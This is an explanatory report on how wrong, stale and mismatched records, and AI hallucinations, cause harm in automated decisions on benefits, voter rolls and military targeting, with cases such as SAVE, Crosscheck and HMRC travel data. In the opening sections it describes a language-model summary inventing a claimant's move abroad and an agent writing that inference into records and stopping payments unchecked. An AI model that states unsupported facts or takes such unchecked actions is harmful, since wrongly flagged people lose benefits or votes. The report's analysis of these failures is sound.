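# Hallucinated and Flawed Data in Automated Decisions About People: How Errors Cause Harm and What Prevents It

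## How automated decisions about people use data, and where errors enter

An automated decision about a person is one in which software does some or all of the work of judging a case, such as whether a family gets a benefit, whether a traveller may enter a country, whether a voter stays on the roll, or what a driver pays for insurance. Some of these systems make the final decision, but many only prepare it by collecting records, writing a summary or picking out cases for an official to look at. Governments have used computers this way for decades, mostly with rules that programmers wrote by hand. More recently they have added language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and begun testing agents built on them.

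All of these systems depend on inputs, the pieces of information about a person or case that a decision relies on. Software may read an input from a record or infer it, or a language model may write it. Because the software uses only these inputs, a claimant who meets every condition can still lose a payment if one input is false. An adverse action is a decision that takes something from a person, such as a payment, a registration, a permit or their liberty. A false positive is a person whom a system wrongly flags as ineligible, fraudulent or dangerous.

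### One claim, from the records to the letter

Teresa Lund is an invented claimant in an invented country. She works part-time in a care home, earns 1,450 a month and receives a housing benefit of 600 a month. By law, claimants must earn less than 2,000 a month and spend no more than 60 days in a row abroad. In June she spent nine days abroad for a funeral. She meets both conditions, so any decision to stop her benefit would be a mistake. In September the benefits agency runs its yearly check.

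Software first fetches her records from three databases. An identity register holds her name, date of birth, national number and address. A tax database holds the wages that employers report each month, and a travel database holds departures and arrivals. These records can be wrong even when the software works as its designers intended. If a shop where Lund worked until January never closed her payroll entry and still reports 900 a month, the tax database will show earnings of 2,350. If she flew out and came home by ferry, and the ferry company sent no passenger list, the travel database will hold a departure but no return. Gaps like this led to the suspension of child benefit payments in the United Kingdom.

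Next the software must work out which records belong to the same person, a task known as record linkage. The tax database uses the national number, so that link is easy. The travel database uses passport numbers and names as airlines type them, and the benefits agency does not hold Lund's passport number. The software therefore compares names and dates of birth, and accepts a link when enough details match. Another Teresa Lund, with the same date of birth, left the country in March and stayed away for five months. Her travel record is accurate, but if the software attaches it to the claimant's file, the software has made a false match, a link between records that belong to different people.

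The file now runs to dozens of pages, including old letters and caseworkers' notes, and a language model condenses it into one. The summary can include a fact that no record contains. The file shows that Lund left in June, with no record of her return, and a two-year-old note says she mentioned a sister abroad. The summary states that she has moved abroad to live with her sister. This is a hallucination, a statement that a language model presents as fact although its sources do not support it. Such a statement is a hallucination even if it happens to be true. An invented fact of this kind is at issue in a Canadian immigration refusal. If the summary had put Lund's earnings at 2,350, it would have been wrong but not a hallucination, because it would have repeated an error in the file. An official who compared the summary with the file would have found no discrepancy.

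The next step is the decision. In an older system, a rule compares her earnings with the limit and her absence with the 60 days. A newer system may instead use an agent, which is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as database queries, and acting on the results. A tool call is one request from an agent to an outside program, with a tool name and arguments such as a person's identifier. To check Lund's wages, an agent might call an earnings tool with her national number and a period. An error can enter here through a wrong query, even when the database correctly returns what was requested. If the call swaps two digits of the number, the tax database returns a stranger's wages. If the call specifies a year instead of a month, the database returns 17,400, which the agent may then compare with a monthly limit of 2,000.

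None of this hurts Lund until the system sends a stop instruction to the payment system and her 600 does not arrive on the first of October. That is the adverse action, and Lund is now a false positive. The error at this step is an unchecked action, because nobody asked the care home, the ferry company or Lund herself before stopping the money. The payment system receives only an identifier and a stop code, and the code is the same whether the record behind it is correct or describes another woman's five months abroad.

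Last, a letter goes out saying that Lund no longer meets the residence condition. If she moved in the spring and the identity register still has her old address, she learns of the decision when her rent payment fails. Even if the letter reaches her, it includes the condition but not the travel record behind the decision, so she has to guess what to disprove.

### Rules, scores and agents

Lund's claim could go through any of three kinds of software, and the errors behave differently in each.

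Fixed rules are the oldest method. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes them as chains of if-then statements and notes that some people would not call them AI. For Lund, the rule would be to stop the payment if reported earnings exceed 2,000. The same inputs always give the same result, and an official can trace it afterwards. This makes rules easy to audit but does not improve the data they use. If a batch of wage reports is wrong, the rule will use the wrong figures for every person in the batch. Most of the well-documented mass errors in benefits come from this kind of software.

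Statistical scoring relies on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. It would give Lund a score for how closely she resembles earlier claimants whose payments turned out to be wrong. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model of this type to pick claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A score is weaker evidence than a rule's output because it cannot show that Lund broke any condition. It can also produce many false positives while looking accurate. If 1% of 200,000 claimants are ineligible, a model that flags 90% of them and 2% of everyone else will flag 1,800 people correctly and 3,960 wrongly. More than two-thirds of the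 people on the review list would then be entitled to their money. The harm depends on what follows a flag, which for Lund could be a ten-minute phone call or a suspension that leaves her unable to pay her rent.

Agents differ from both because nobody has written down their steps in advance. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, notes that there is no universally agreed definition of an agent. In its customer service example, a generative system can answer a question about an order, while an agent can work with other software to process the return.

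Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe the process as a loop. At each step the agent observes only part of the state of the world. It updates its memory using the previous memory, the new observation, its own previous reasoning and the feedback from its last action. It generates a plan from the memory and the observation, then selects an action based on the plan and the memory. The action changes the environment, and the loop starts again. The agent samples both the plan and the action from probability distributions, so the same file can lead to different steps on different days. The loop matters for Lund because the agent sees only the records it has fetched and stores its own earlier reasoning in memory beside facts from the databases. A guess about the sister in step two can therefore be used in step five.

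Agents therefore add three risks to the older ones. First, they choose which records to fetch. An agent that never queries the ferry company's list will not find the return journey, and the file will not show the omission. Second, they fill gaps with plausible text where a rule-based program would have stopped at a missing field. Third, they can write results back. If an agent enters "resident abroad" in the agency's case system, the next program to open the file reads it as a record. Arunkumar and colleagues note that once a model can take actions, its hallucinations can become concrete failures rather than only incorrect text.

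Developers know this, and many restrict what their agents can decide. Arunkumar and colleagues report a shift in practice towards designs in which people specify the permitted steps and the points that need human approval, and the model makes the local choices. Promise, a company that sells AI to benefits programmes, describes its product as a hybrid of a language model and fixed rules, which handles routine cases and leaves human reviewers more time for the rest. An outsider therefore learns little from the word "agent" on a brochure, and more from knowing which tools the model can call and whether any of them changes a record or a payment.

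### How far agents decide cases in late 2026

Official documents from 2026 show wide use of AI around decisions about people, but little sign of AI agents making those decisions alone. The United States publishes an unusually detailed inventory of federal AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to list their uses, including those in development, on trial or recently retired. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, 69% more than the year before. Among uses whose stage was reported, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet started. At the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, 17 uses support service delivery and benefits processing. The inventory doesn't cover the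 Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, state governments, or private insurers, lenders and employers, so it doesn't show how far AI agents decide cases there.

It is also weak where a tool falls between making a decision and helping someone make it. Agencies must report their safeguards only for deployed "high-impact" uses, those in which AI output is the principal basis for a decision or action. The earlier, wider test covered uses in which AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. Brookings found 445 high-impact uses under the new test, and more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. It also matched entries across the two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32 of them, more than half because the AI was not the principal basis.

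Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told the same outlet that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Lund's file suggests that she is right. On paper, an official's judgement is the principal basis for stopping Lund's benefit. But if the official reads only the one-page summary, the invented move to her sister's determines the outcome. Yet OMB lists summarising a lengthy report among the everyday uses that an agency may declare collectively, unless the agency judges a particular use to be high-impact. Similarly, the federal personnel agency has said that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the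 stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which pays disability compensation to former members of the armed forces, uses automated tools to assist its claims staff. Its AI inventory lists 28 uses in benefits processing, and Government Executive (2026) reports that most of them were still in pre-deployment. One tool already in use, Automated Decision Support, retrieves information for claims staff. Another fills in memos about toxic exposure using information already in veterans' records. The department reports that this second tool was 98.12% accurate over more than 181,000 forms (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*). If that rate counts whole forms, about 3,400 of them reached staff with an error.

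In July 2026 Robert Orifici, a senior technology official at the department, told a House subcommittee that every disability claim is decided by a trained employee, "not by AI or automation" (quoted in FedScoop). *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, said some employees say they get incorrect information from the claims technologies. Her account is second-hand and gives no numbers, but the department's own accuracy figure would lead one to expect such errors. Both statements can be true, in which case whether the errors affect decisions depends on how closely the employee checks the information.

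Social Security's plans for AI go beyond its current use. Its chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, said in June 2026 that agentic AI was ready for the agency's core work, but warned that "it can do things that you may not expect". The tool Peltier described as in daily use is a chatbot that searches policy documents and gives staff a link to the passage, MeriTalk reports. A mistake by this chatbot can mislead an employee about the rules, but it does not decide claims.

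Other governments have set larger targets. The United Arab Emirates aims to move half of its government operations, services and tasks to agentic AI within two years, under the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). A programme in Dubai will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). These plans don't show how many cases AI agents decide today.

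Vendors already offer AI for every stage of a benefits claim. Microsoft's *Improve benefits eligibility determination and distribution with AI automations* lays out a design that runs from the application form through the eligibility decision to the payment. The boldest claim about actual use comes from an American state agency, which said that its system had learned all of the state's eligibility rules on its own and cleared a massive backlog of claims in one month. Ho, Martin and colleagues cite it as an example of understaffed agencies experimenting with AI. If the claim is accurate, that system comes much closer to making decisions itself than anything the federal agencies describe, though clearing the backlog does not show that the decisions were right.

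Applicants use AI too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions of AI increasing the volume of applications, complaints and other requests, mostly because language models make text easy to produce. Lund's application may therefore contain sentences that a model wrote, which the agency's model will process as input. The additional requests also reach offices that have lost staff. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026 because of cuts.

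## Wrong, missing and out-of-date records

Rules, scores and agents all start from records that somebody else made, often years earlier and for a different purpose. People sometimes falsify records, but ordinary record-keeping also produces plenty of errors.

### How a record goes wrong

The simplest fault is a data entry mistake, such as when a clerk mistypes a date of birth or ticks the wrong box, so the database doesn't match the form. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported in February 2026 that election workers in Denton County, Texas, had registered 14 people who had marked on their forms that they were not citizens. Mistakes like this are fairly easy to find by checking the database against the form.

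An event that nobody recorded, such as Teresa Lund's ferry trip home, is harder to find. The US government has this problem with children who immigrate as permanent residents ("green card" holders) and automatically become citizens through a parent. If the family never updates the child's records, official databases can keep listing the child as a green card holder. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles citizenship applications, said this is one of the most common ways it mistakes a citizen for a noncitizen, according to The Washington Times (2026).

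Other records were correct when written but have since gone out of date. People move, change jobs, marry and become citizens, and the database keeps whatever they last reported. Because the information was entered correctly, an auditor who compares the entry with the original form will find nothing wrong.

Data that is accurate for the office that collected it can also mislead another office that uses it. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of USCIS, said it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Most of them had applied to register but were still in "pending" status and had never been on the rolls, according to *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (Groves, 2026).

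### How often records are wrong

Credit files are among the best-measured records because Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to study them. Its *Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003* (2012) covers 1,001 randomly selected people, who each reviewed their reports from the three national credit bureaus with a researcher's help and disputed anything that looked wrong and could affect their credit score. Of the participants, 26% found at least one such potential error. After the disputes, 21% got a bureau to change at least one report, 13% saw their score change, and 5.2% saw it rise enough to move them into a better risk tier, which could mean a cheaper car loan.

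A reader could mistake any of those four numbers for "the error rate". The 26% may include people who misread a correct entry. The 21% may also include correct entries, because a bureau must delete a disputed item that it cannot verify. The 5.2% leaves out errors that did not matter for a loan that year.

Social Security's master file, a much larger register, covers everyone with a Social Security number. The agency's inspector general audited it in *Accuracy of the Social Security Administration's Numident File* (2006), using a sample of 2,430 records split equally between native-born citizens, foreign-born citizens and noncitizens. The audit counted a wrong name, birth date, citizenship status or death entry as an error if it could produce a wrong answer when an employer checked a new worker. It estimated that 17.8 million of 435 million records (4.1%) contained errors, and that the citizenship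 entry was wrong for about 3.3 million foreign-born citizens. The totals will have changed since 2006, but election officials now depend on the same citizenship field.

A register's overall error rate doesn't carry over to every use of it. If a register lists 1,000 people as noncitizens and 100 of them have since become citizens, its entries are correct for 90% of them. But if 60 of the new citizens have registered to vote, and 6 of the 900 noncitizens are on the voter roll by mistake, comparing the register with the roll returns 66 names, and 60 of them belong to citizens. The numbers are invented, but the effect is general. People who register to vote are mostly citizens, so the comparison disproportionately finds people whose entries are out of date.

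### SAVE and the citizenship of voters

The US government began running this kind of search on a large scale in 2025, using the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE), which dates from 1986. For decades agencies used SAVE to check the status of noncitizens who applied for public benefits, according to the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). It was of little use to election offices because they had to pay for searches and run them one at a time, and each search needed an immigration number that voters don't give when they register.

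In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to federal citizenship data, and officials at USCIS, which runs SAVE, worked to a 30-day deadline. The new version of SAVE, launched in May, drew on Social Security's records for the first time and let a state search its whole voter roll at once. David Jennings, a senior official in the responsible division, said on a recorded call that his team had "tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks". His superior, Brian Broderick, told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that the work was neither reckless nor untested.

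SAVE looks people up in databases in a fixed order, so it belongs with the older rule-based systems, not with AI agents. A state uploads a voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. SAVE passes these to Social Security, which looks for a match and returns the person's details, including citizenship status. If that status is not "citizen", DHS searches other databases. SAVE then either confirms that the person is a citizen or requests that the state resubmit the query with more information. If SAVE still can't confirm citizenship, the state must ask the voter for proof.

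According to that description, SAVE can confirm that someone is a citizen or fail to confirm it. A failure is weak evidence that the person is a noncitizen, because missing data can also cause it. Yet states received lists of the people SAVE had failed to confirm, described as "potential noncitizens", and several acted on them.

Immigrants who have become citizens are the most likely to end up on such a list. Social Security records an immigrant's status when it issues their number, often years before they become a citizen through USCIS. According to *Is the federal SAVE tool booting naturalized citizens from voter rolls?* (Putterman, 2026), Social Security has historically relied on new citizens to report the change in person. The League of Women Voters, which sued over the overhaul, says the agency does not consistently update the entry on its own, and that citizenship data are also incomplete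 for citizens born before 1981.

DHS, which runs SAVE, already holds the missing fact. A USCIS official told Missouri that some of the most accurate citizenship information was in the department's own records, but that SAVE could not search it without the person's DHS identifier, which staff can't always locate. Passport data, which are more up to date for some foreign-born citizens, were added only after states had run their first searches. SAVE identified one Missouri voter as a noncitizen in October 2025 and as a citizen in a later search, and the official attributed the change to the passport data.

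### What the counties found

County officials were the first to check the flags against other information. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, Missouri, found that the second person on her list of 74 had registered at his naturalisation ceremony with help from one of her own staff, whose initials were on the form. The table gives the results that ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected for six counties.

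| County | Voters flagged | Since cleared | What cleared them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 (55%) | Revised list |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 (81%) | Revised list |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 (14%) | Voters' own proof of citizenship |
| Travis, Texas | 97 | 11 (11%) | State driver's licence agency |
| Potter, Texas | 9 | 3 (33%) | State driver's licence agency |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 (55%) | County checks |

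The low percentages in Denton and Travis are minimums. Denton's staff could settle only 26 of the 84 cases. Twelve were citizens, and election workers had registered the other 14 people by mistake. Citizens therefore made up 46% of the settled cases, and 58 cases remain unexplained. Frank Phillips, who runs the county's elections, followed the state's instructions and removed everyone who missed the deadline to prove citizenship, but he fears that some were eligible.

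The Travis figure is in dispute. The Washington Times cites a county filing in which officials wrote that the state had already verified the citizenship of 65 of the 97. That would make the error rate 67%, not 11%. The 65 may include everyone who registered through the driver's licence agency, which asks for proof of citizenship, but neither outlet explains the difference.

The Missouri secretary of state's office told counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting while it verified the results. St. Louis's election board declined on its lawyer's advice. About 70 clerks from both parties then wrote to the speaker of the state House that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls. In January 2026 the state sent out shorter lists and told counties to restore the voters it had flagged in error. When asked whether it was a problem to bar people first and verify later, the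 secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said that was a "good point".

### Texas and the records it already held

In October 2025, Texas announced that it had run more than 18 million registered voters through SAVE and found 2,724 potential noncitizens. It sent the names to the counties and told them to demand proof of citizenship from anyone they could not clear, then cancel the registrations of those who did not reply.

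The state could have checked many of the names itself. Its Department of Public Safety, which issues driver's licences, also registers voters. It requires proof of citizenship, such as a passport, when it registers them, and it keeps a copy. Counties later found that hundreds of the flagged voters had registered that way, according to Votebeat, a news outlet that covers elections. The secretary of state's office sent out the lists without consulting the department, and a spokesperson said the office was not an investigative agency. For some computer matches, the US Privacy Act already requires a flag to be checked against a second source before anyone acts on it.

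Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa, became a citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalised, so he had no naturalisation of his own to record. His county removed him from the voter roll when he did not answer its letter in time. He got back on by showing a renewed passport (Joffe-Block, 2026, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters*).

Voters and civil rights groups sued Texas in March 2026 over the missing check, and the state eventually asked the department to check the list. In late July, Christina Adkins, the state elections director, told counties to immediately reinstate any voter who had already shown the department proof of citizenship (Contreras, 2026, *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*). By mid-September, nearly eleven months after the announcement, the state had confirmed that nearly 600 flagged voters were citizens.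 It had also referred 117 people for investigation (Contreras, 2026, *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*).

Six hundred is about 22% of 2,724. In February, a ProPublica and Tribune survey that got usable data from 97 counties put the share of flags proven wrong at just over 5%. Both counts covered the same flags. The measured error rate quadrupled mainly because someone checked the right records, which is a reason to distrust a low error rate from any agency that hasn't done a similar check.

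A national study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, also found that 22% of the people SAVE flagged were citizens, and that the true share was "likely higher" (Stella, 2026, *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*). NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that in September the government said SAVE had flagged 28,635 of the more than 65 million voters checked in 26 states. If 22% of them are citizens, about 6,300 citizens have had their right to vote questioned because of a bad record.

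### The case for SAVE

Some of the flags were right. Besides Denton's 14, Polk County in Florida confirmed 69 noncitizens and removed them. Alachua County removed nine, three of whom had voted in the past four years, according to Putterman. Polk could not say how many people SAVE had flagged in total, so the tool's error rate there cannot be calculated. Adkins, the Texas official, said most of the SAVE data were consistent with the driver's licence agency's records.

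Supporters also cite accuracy. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project told The Washington Times that she was "pretty happy" with 98% for a government program. That figure, down from 99% a year earlier, comes from USCIS's report to Congress. It covers the manual checks that staff make when someone who claims to be a citizen is flagged, and does not mean that 98% of the names on a state's list are noncitizens. Accuracy across all voters is even less informative, because it would exceed 99.9% even if every flag were wrong, as long as SAVE missed no noncitizens.

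A better argument is that SAVE works well for confirming citizenship, though not for ruling it out. It can confirm the citizenship of most voters at no cost to the states, and the Bipartisan Policy Center recommends it for that purpose, provided that officials check any flags against other information. Broderick similarly leaves the states to decide what to do about people whose citizenship SAVE can't confirm. This division of labour is reasonable if the states do their part, but in the autumn of 2025 Texas passed the job to its counties with little guidance, and Missouri suspended voters before checking the flags.

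For the long term, the think tank would prefer that Congress adapt a different system, which Social Security built in 2004 to verify new voters. That system might be more accurate, but it would presumably have the same outdated citizenship entries unless Social Security also updates them.

### The court rulings

On 22 June 2026, federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the overhauled SAVE. She found that it violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, and wrote that agencies had "haphazardly combined" private data, including citizenship data they knew to be unreliable. In July, another federal judge ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana because of an earlier settlement with those states. According to Votebeat, neither ruling stopped Texas from continuing to investigate the voters it had already flagged.

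An appeals court panel refused, by two votes to one, to suspend Sooknanan's order. The Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September, over the dissent of its three liberal justices. The majority reasoned that a 1996 immigration law lets DHS receive citizenship information from other agencies despite the privacy statutes, so the plaintiffs would probably lose. It did not find that the data were reliable, and it accepted that one plaintiff, a naturalised voter in Louisiana, had shown that her Social Security record was out of date. It relied on this to conclude that the plaintiffs could probably sue. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had ignored the harm to recently naturalised citizens, who might lose their registration or have to prove their status before voting.

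The order lets the overhauled SAVE run while the litigation continues. Federal law separately bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election. The administration and Republican state officials argue that this ban should not protect noncitizens who registered improperly.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Out-of-date information may have had far worse consequences in Iran, where a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children in February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one about every 86 seconds,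 but many people work in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

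If the press accounts are right about the intelligence, the error resembles the ones in SAVE, because people acted on an out-of-date description, in this case of a place. AI's role is much less certain. It is not known whether the software proposed the school as a target or only displayed what analysts had entered earlier. It is also not known whether anyone compared the entry with a recent image.

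### Why a model cannot detect a stale record from the record alone

A more capable model would not solve this by reading the record more carefully. Suppose two women received Social Security numbers in 2009 as green card holders. One became a citizen in 2019 without telling Social Security, and the other never became a citizen. Their records are now identical in every field that bears on citizenship. Any program given only those fields, from an if-then rule to the largest language model, has the same input for both women and so cannot distinguish them. A model that samples its answers may vary from one run to the next, but the probability of each answer is the same for both women.

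A model can estimate the odds that an entry is out of date. If 4% of people with this status naturalise each year, about a third of them will have done so after ten years (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34). A system that has the date when somebody last confirmed the entry can treat an old one as doubtful and request a check, but it still can't identify which third of the people are now citizens.

To tell the two women apart, the system needs a second source that recorded the later event. Agreement between two databases is not enough if both recorded the same green card in 2009. In April 2026 Jane Nelson, then the Texas secretary of state, wrote to USCIS that some driver's licence records in her state also had people's current citizenship wrong. Adkins's remark that the two sets of data mostly matched is therefore less reassuring, since some of the matches may be shared mistakes.

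Voters who are wrongly flagged may already have proof of their citizenship. SAVE's first pass flagged Zuzana Kocsisova, a St. Louis voter who was born in Slovakia and became a citizen in 2019. She keeps her naturalisation certificate with a letter from President Trump congratulating her on becoming a citizen.

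## False matches and wrong inferences when databases are joined

Joining databases can produce a false result even when no record is out of date or otherwise wrong. The software may make a false match, as when it attributes the other Teresa Lund's five months abroad to the claimant. It may also draw a wrong inference from a correct match, as when it finds the claimant's flight out but no return and classes her as having emigrated. Fixed matching rules and simple arithmetic can cause both errors without any language model.

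### How software scores a possible match

In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, published what is now the standard method for linking records that have no personal ID number in common.

Their method compares two records field by field, using two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people change names and clerks misspell them. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. If the field agrees, the software adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's score. If it disagrees, the software adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong to one person.

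An agency can estimate m from pairs it already knows to be correct, and u from pairs picked at random. Take these invented values for Lund's country:

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.002 | +8.89 | −4.32 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.49 | −3.31 |
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.00005 | +14.26 | −5.64 |

Date of birth counts the most because strangers rarely have the same one. A field for sex, with an m of 0.99 and a u of 0.5, would add only about one point.

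The software sums the weights and compares the total with two thresholds. It links pairs above the upper threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends those in between to a clerk. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any error rates an agency will tolerate, this rule leaves the fewest pairs for clerks to check.

Suppose the benefits agency sets its thresholds at 10 and 25. The other Teresa Lund's travel record matches the claimant's details on all three fields and scores 29.64, so the software links it to the claimant automatically. The airline typed "Theresa" on the record of the claimant's own trip in June, so that record scores 8.89 − 3.31 + 14.26 = 19.84 and goes to a clerk. The clerk never sees the stranger's record. Many systems give partial credit for near-identical spellings, which would raise the score of the claimant's own record but leave the stranger's unchanged.

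Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent, but names and birth dates are related. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) found that American voters named June were often born in June, and that many named Josefina were born on 19 March, the name day for Josefina. First names also go in and out of fashion, so two people who share one are more likely than average to be close in age. When fields are related like this, the total weight overstates the evidence for a match. Using one value of u for every surname causes a similar problem, because two records that share the surname Smith then get as much weight as two that share a very rare one.

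### Why large files produce false matches

With the values in the table, the chance that two strangers agree on all three fields is 0.002 × 0.01 × 0.00005, or one in a billion. But an agency that checks a million claimants against a million travellers is comparing 10¹² pairs, so it should expect about 1,000 false matches.

The share of links that are false depends on how many true matches there are. If half of the claimants are among the travellers, about 419,000 of them will agree on all three fields, and the roughly 1,000 false matches will make up about a quarter of one percent of the links. If the agency instead uses a list of a million people who stayed abroad too long, and only 500 claimants are on it, there will still be about 1,000 false matches but only about 419 true ones, so 70% of the links will be false. The share rises, even with the same fields, weights and thresholds, because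 there are far fewer true matches and about as many coincidences.

The agency can miss this problem in a small test. If it tries out its software on 10,000 claimants and 10,000 travellers, it compares 10⁸ pairs and should expect only 0.1 false matches, so it will probably see none. Each time both files double in size, the expected number of false matches quadruples while the number of true matches only doubles. Adding another identifier helps much more than choosing the threshold carefully. Two strangers share the last four digits of a national number one time in 10,000, so also comparing those digits would cut the expected 1,000 false matches to 0.1.

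### Crosscheck and the search for double voters

The Interstate Crosscheck Program, which Kansas ran for a group of states from 2005, compared the states' voter rolls without that identifier. It flagged two registrations as possible duplicates if they had the same first name, last name and date of birth. In 2012 it processed more than 45 million registrations and flagged more than a million.

Goel and colleagues tested the flags with data from Iowa, the only state able to supply what they needed. Before the 2012 election, Crosscheck had sent Iowa a list of 100,140 pairs of registrations, each with one in Iowa and one elsewhere. Iowa told the researchers whether the last four digits of the Social Security numbers in each pair matched, which gave them a nearly definitive way to check whether both registrations belonged to the same person.

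Both sets of digits were available for 34,900 pairs, and they agreed in 25,987 of them. So about three-quarters of the flags that the researchers could check were correct, meaning that one person had two registrations. Double registration is common and is not a sign of fraud. *Cross-State Strategic Voting* (Dahl, Engelberg and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 3% of US voters are registered in two states.

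Politicians and the public were more interested in people who had voted twice. In 1,483 of the pairs, votes were cast under both registrations, but in 1,476 of those the digits differed, so the votes came from two different people. The matching rule was therefore wrong about 99.5% of the apparent double votes, even though it was right about double registration 74% of the time. People with two registrations normally use only one of them, while two strangers with the same name and birthday each use their own. Selecting the pairs in which both registrations were used to vote therefore removed nearly all the true matches.

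Even the seven remaining pairs may not all be double votes. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina state representative, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004. His mother had voted in South Carolina, where he grew up, and because of a poll manager's mistake she had signed beside his old registration instead of her own.

To estimate double voting nationally, Goel and colleagues calculated how many matches chance alone would produce and subtracted them. If 200 voters share a full name and a birth year, they form 19,900 pairs, and about 19,900/365 ≈ 55 of those pairs will share a birthday. Finding 60 would therefore suggest about five double votes. Applied to the 2012 election, with corrections for uneven birthdays, the method gave at most one double vote for every 4,000 voters. If clerks had wrongly recorded who voted in 1.3% of cases, those errors would explain nearly all of these apparent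 double votes. The researchers compared poll books in Philadelphia with the electronic records and found that about 1% of the people who had not voted were recorded as having voted.

Even when a match was correct, officials could cancel the wrong registration. Crosscheck advised states to cancel the older registration when the digits matched and the middle names were consistent, and an Indiana law required much the same based on name and birth date alone. But in 2,542 of Iowa's true duplicates, the voter had used only the older registration. Some may have moved away and come back, and some states reset the registration date whenever a voter updates a record. Cancelling the older registrations would have obstructed more than 300 legitimate votes for each double vote prevented.

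The Iowa data cover only one state's matches, and 65% of the pairs lacked the digits for at least one registration. Goel and colleagues calculate that even if double voting were five to ten times more common than in their sample, the policy would still block far more legitimate votes than double votes. Kansas suspended the programme in December 2019 to settle a lawsuit over its handling of voters' private data.

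### Child benefit and the missing return flights

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but some keep claiming after they move abroad. HMRC can easily miss this because it may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these claimants using travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

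The data were mainly passenger details that airlines send to the Home Office before a flight. These details record an intention to travel, so a person who cancels a trip or misses a plane can appear to have left. Britain does not collect border control data when people leave, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold the border data on arrivals. The matching also used only flights, so a family that flew to Spain and came home by ferry looked the same as one that stayed there. The Home Office told HMRC that the data could not establish residence on their own and were only a starting point for enquiries.

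In a pilot between March and December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then looked these people up in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If a claimant had evidently kept a job in the UK during or after the supposed absence, staff dropped the case without contacting the family. This check removed 12% of the matches.

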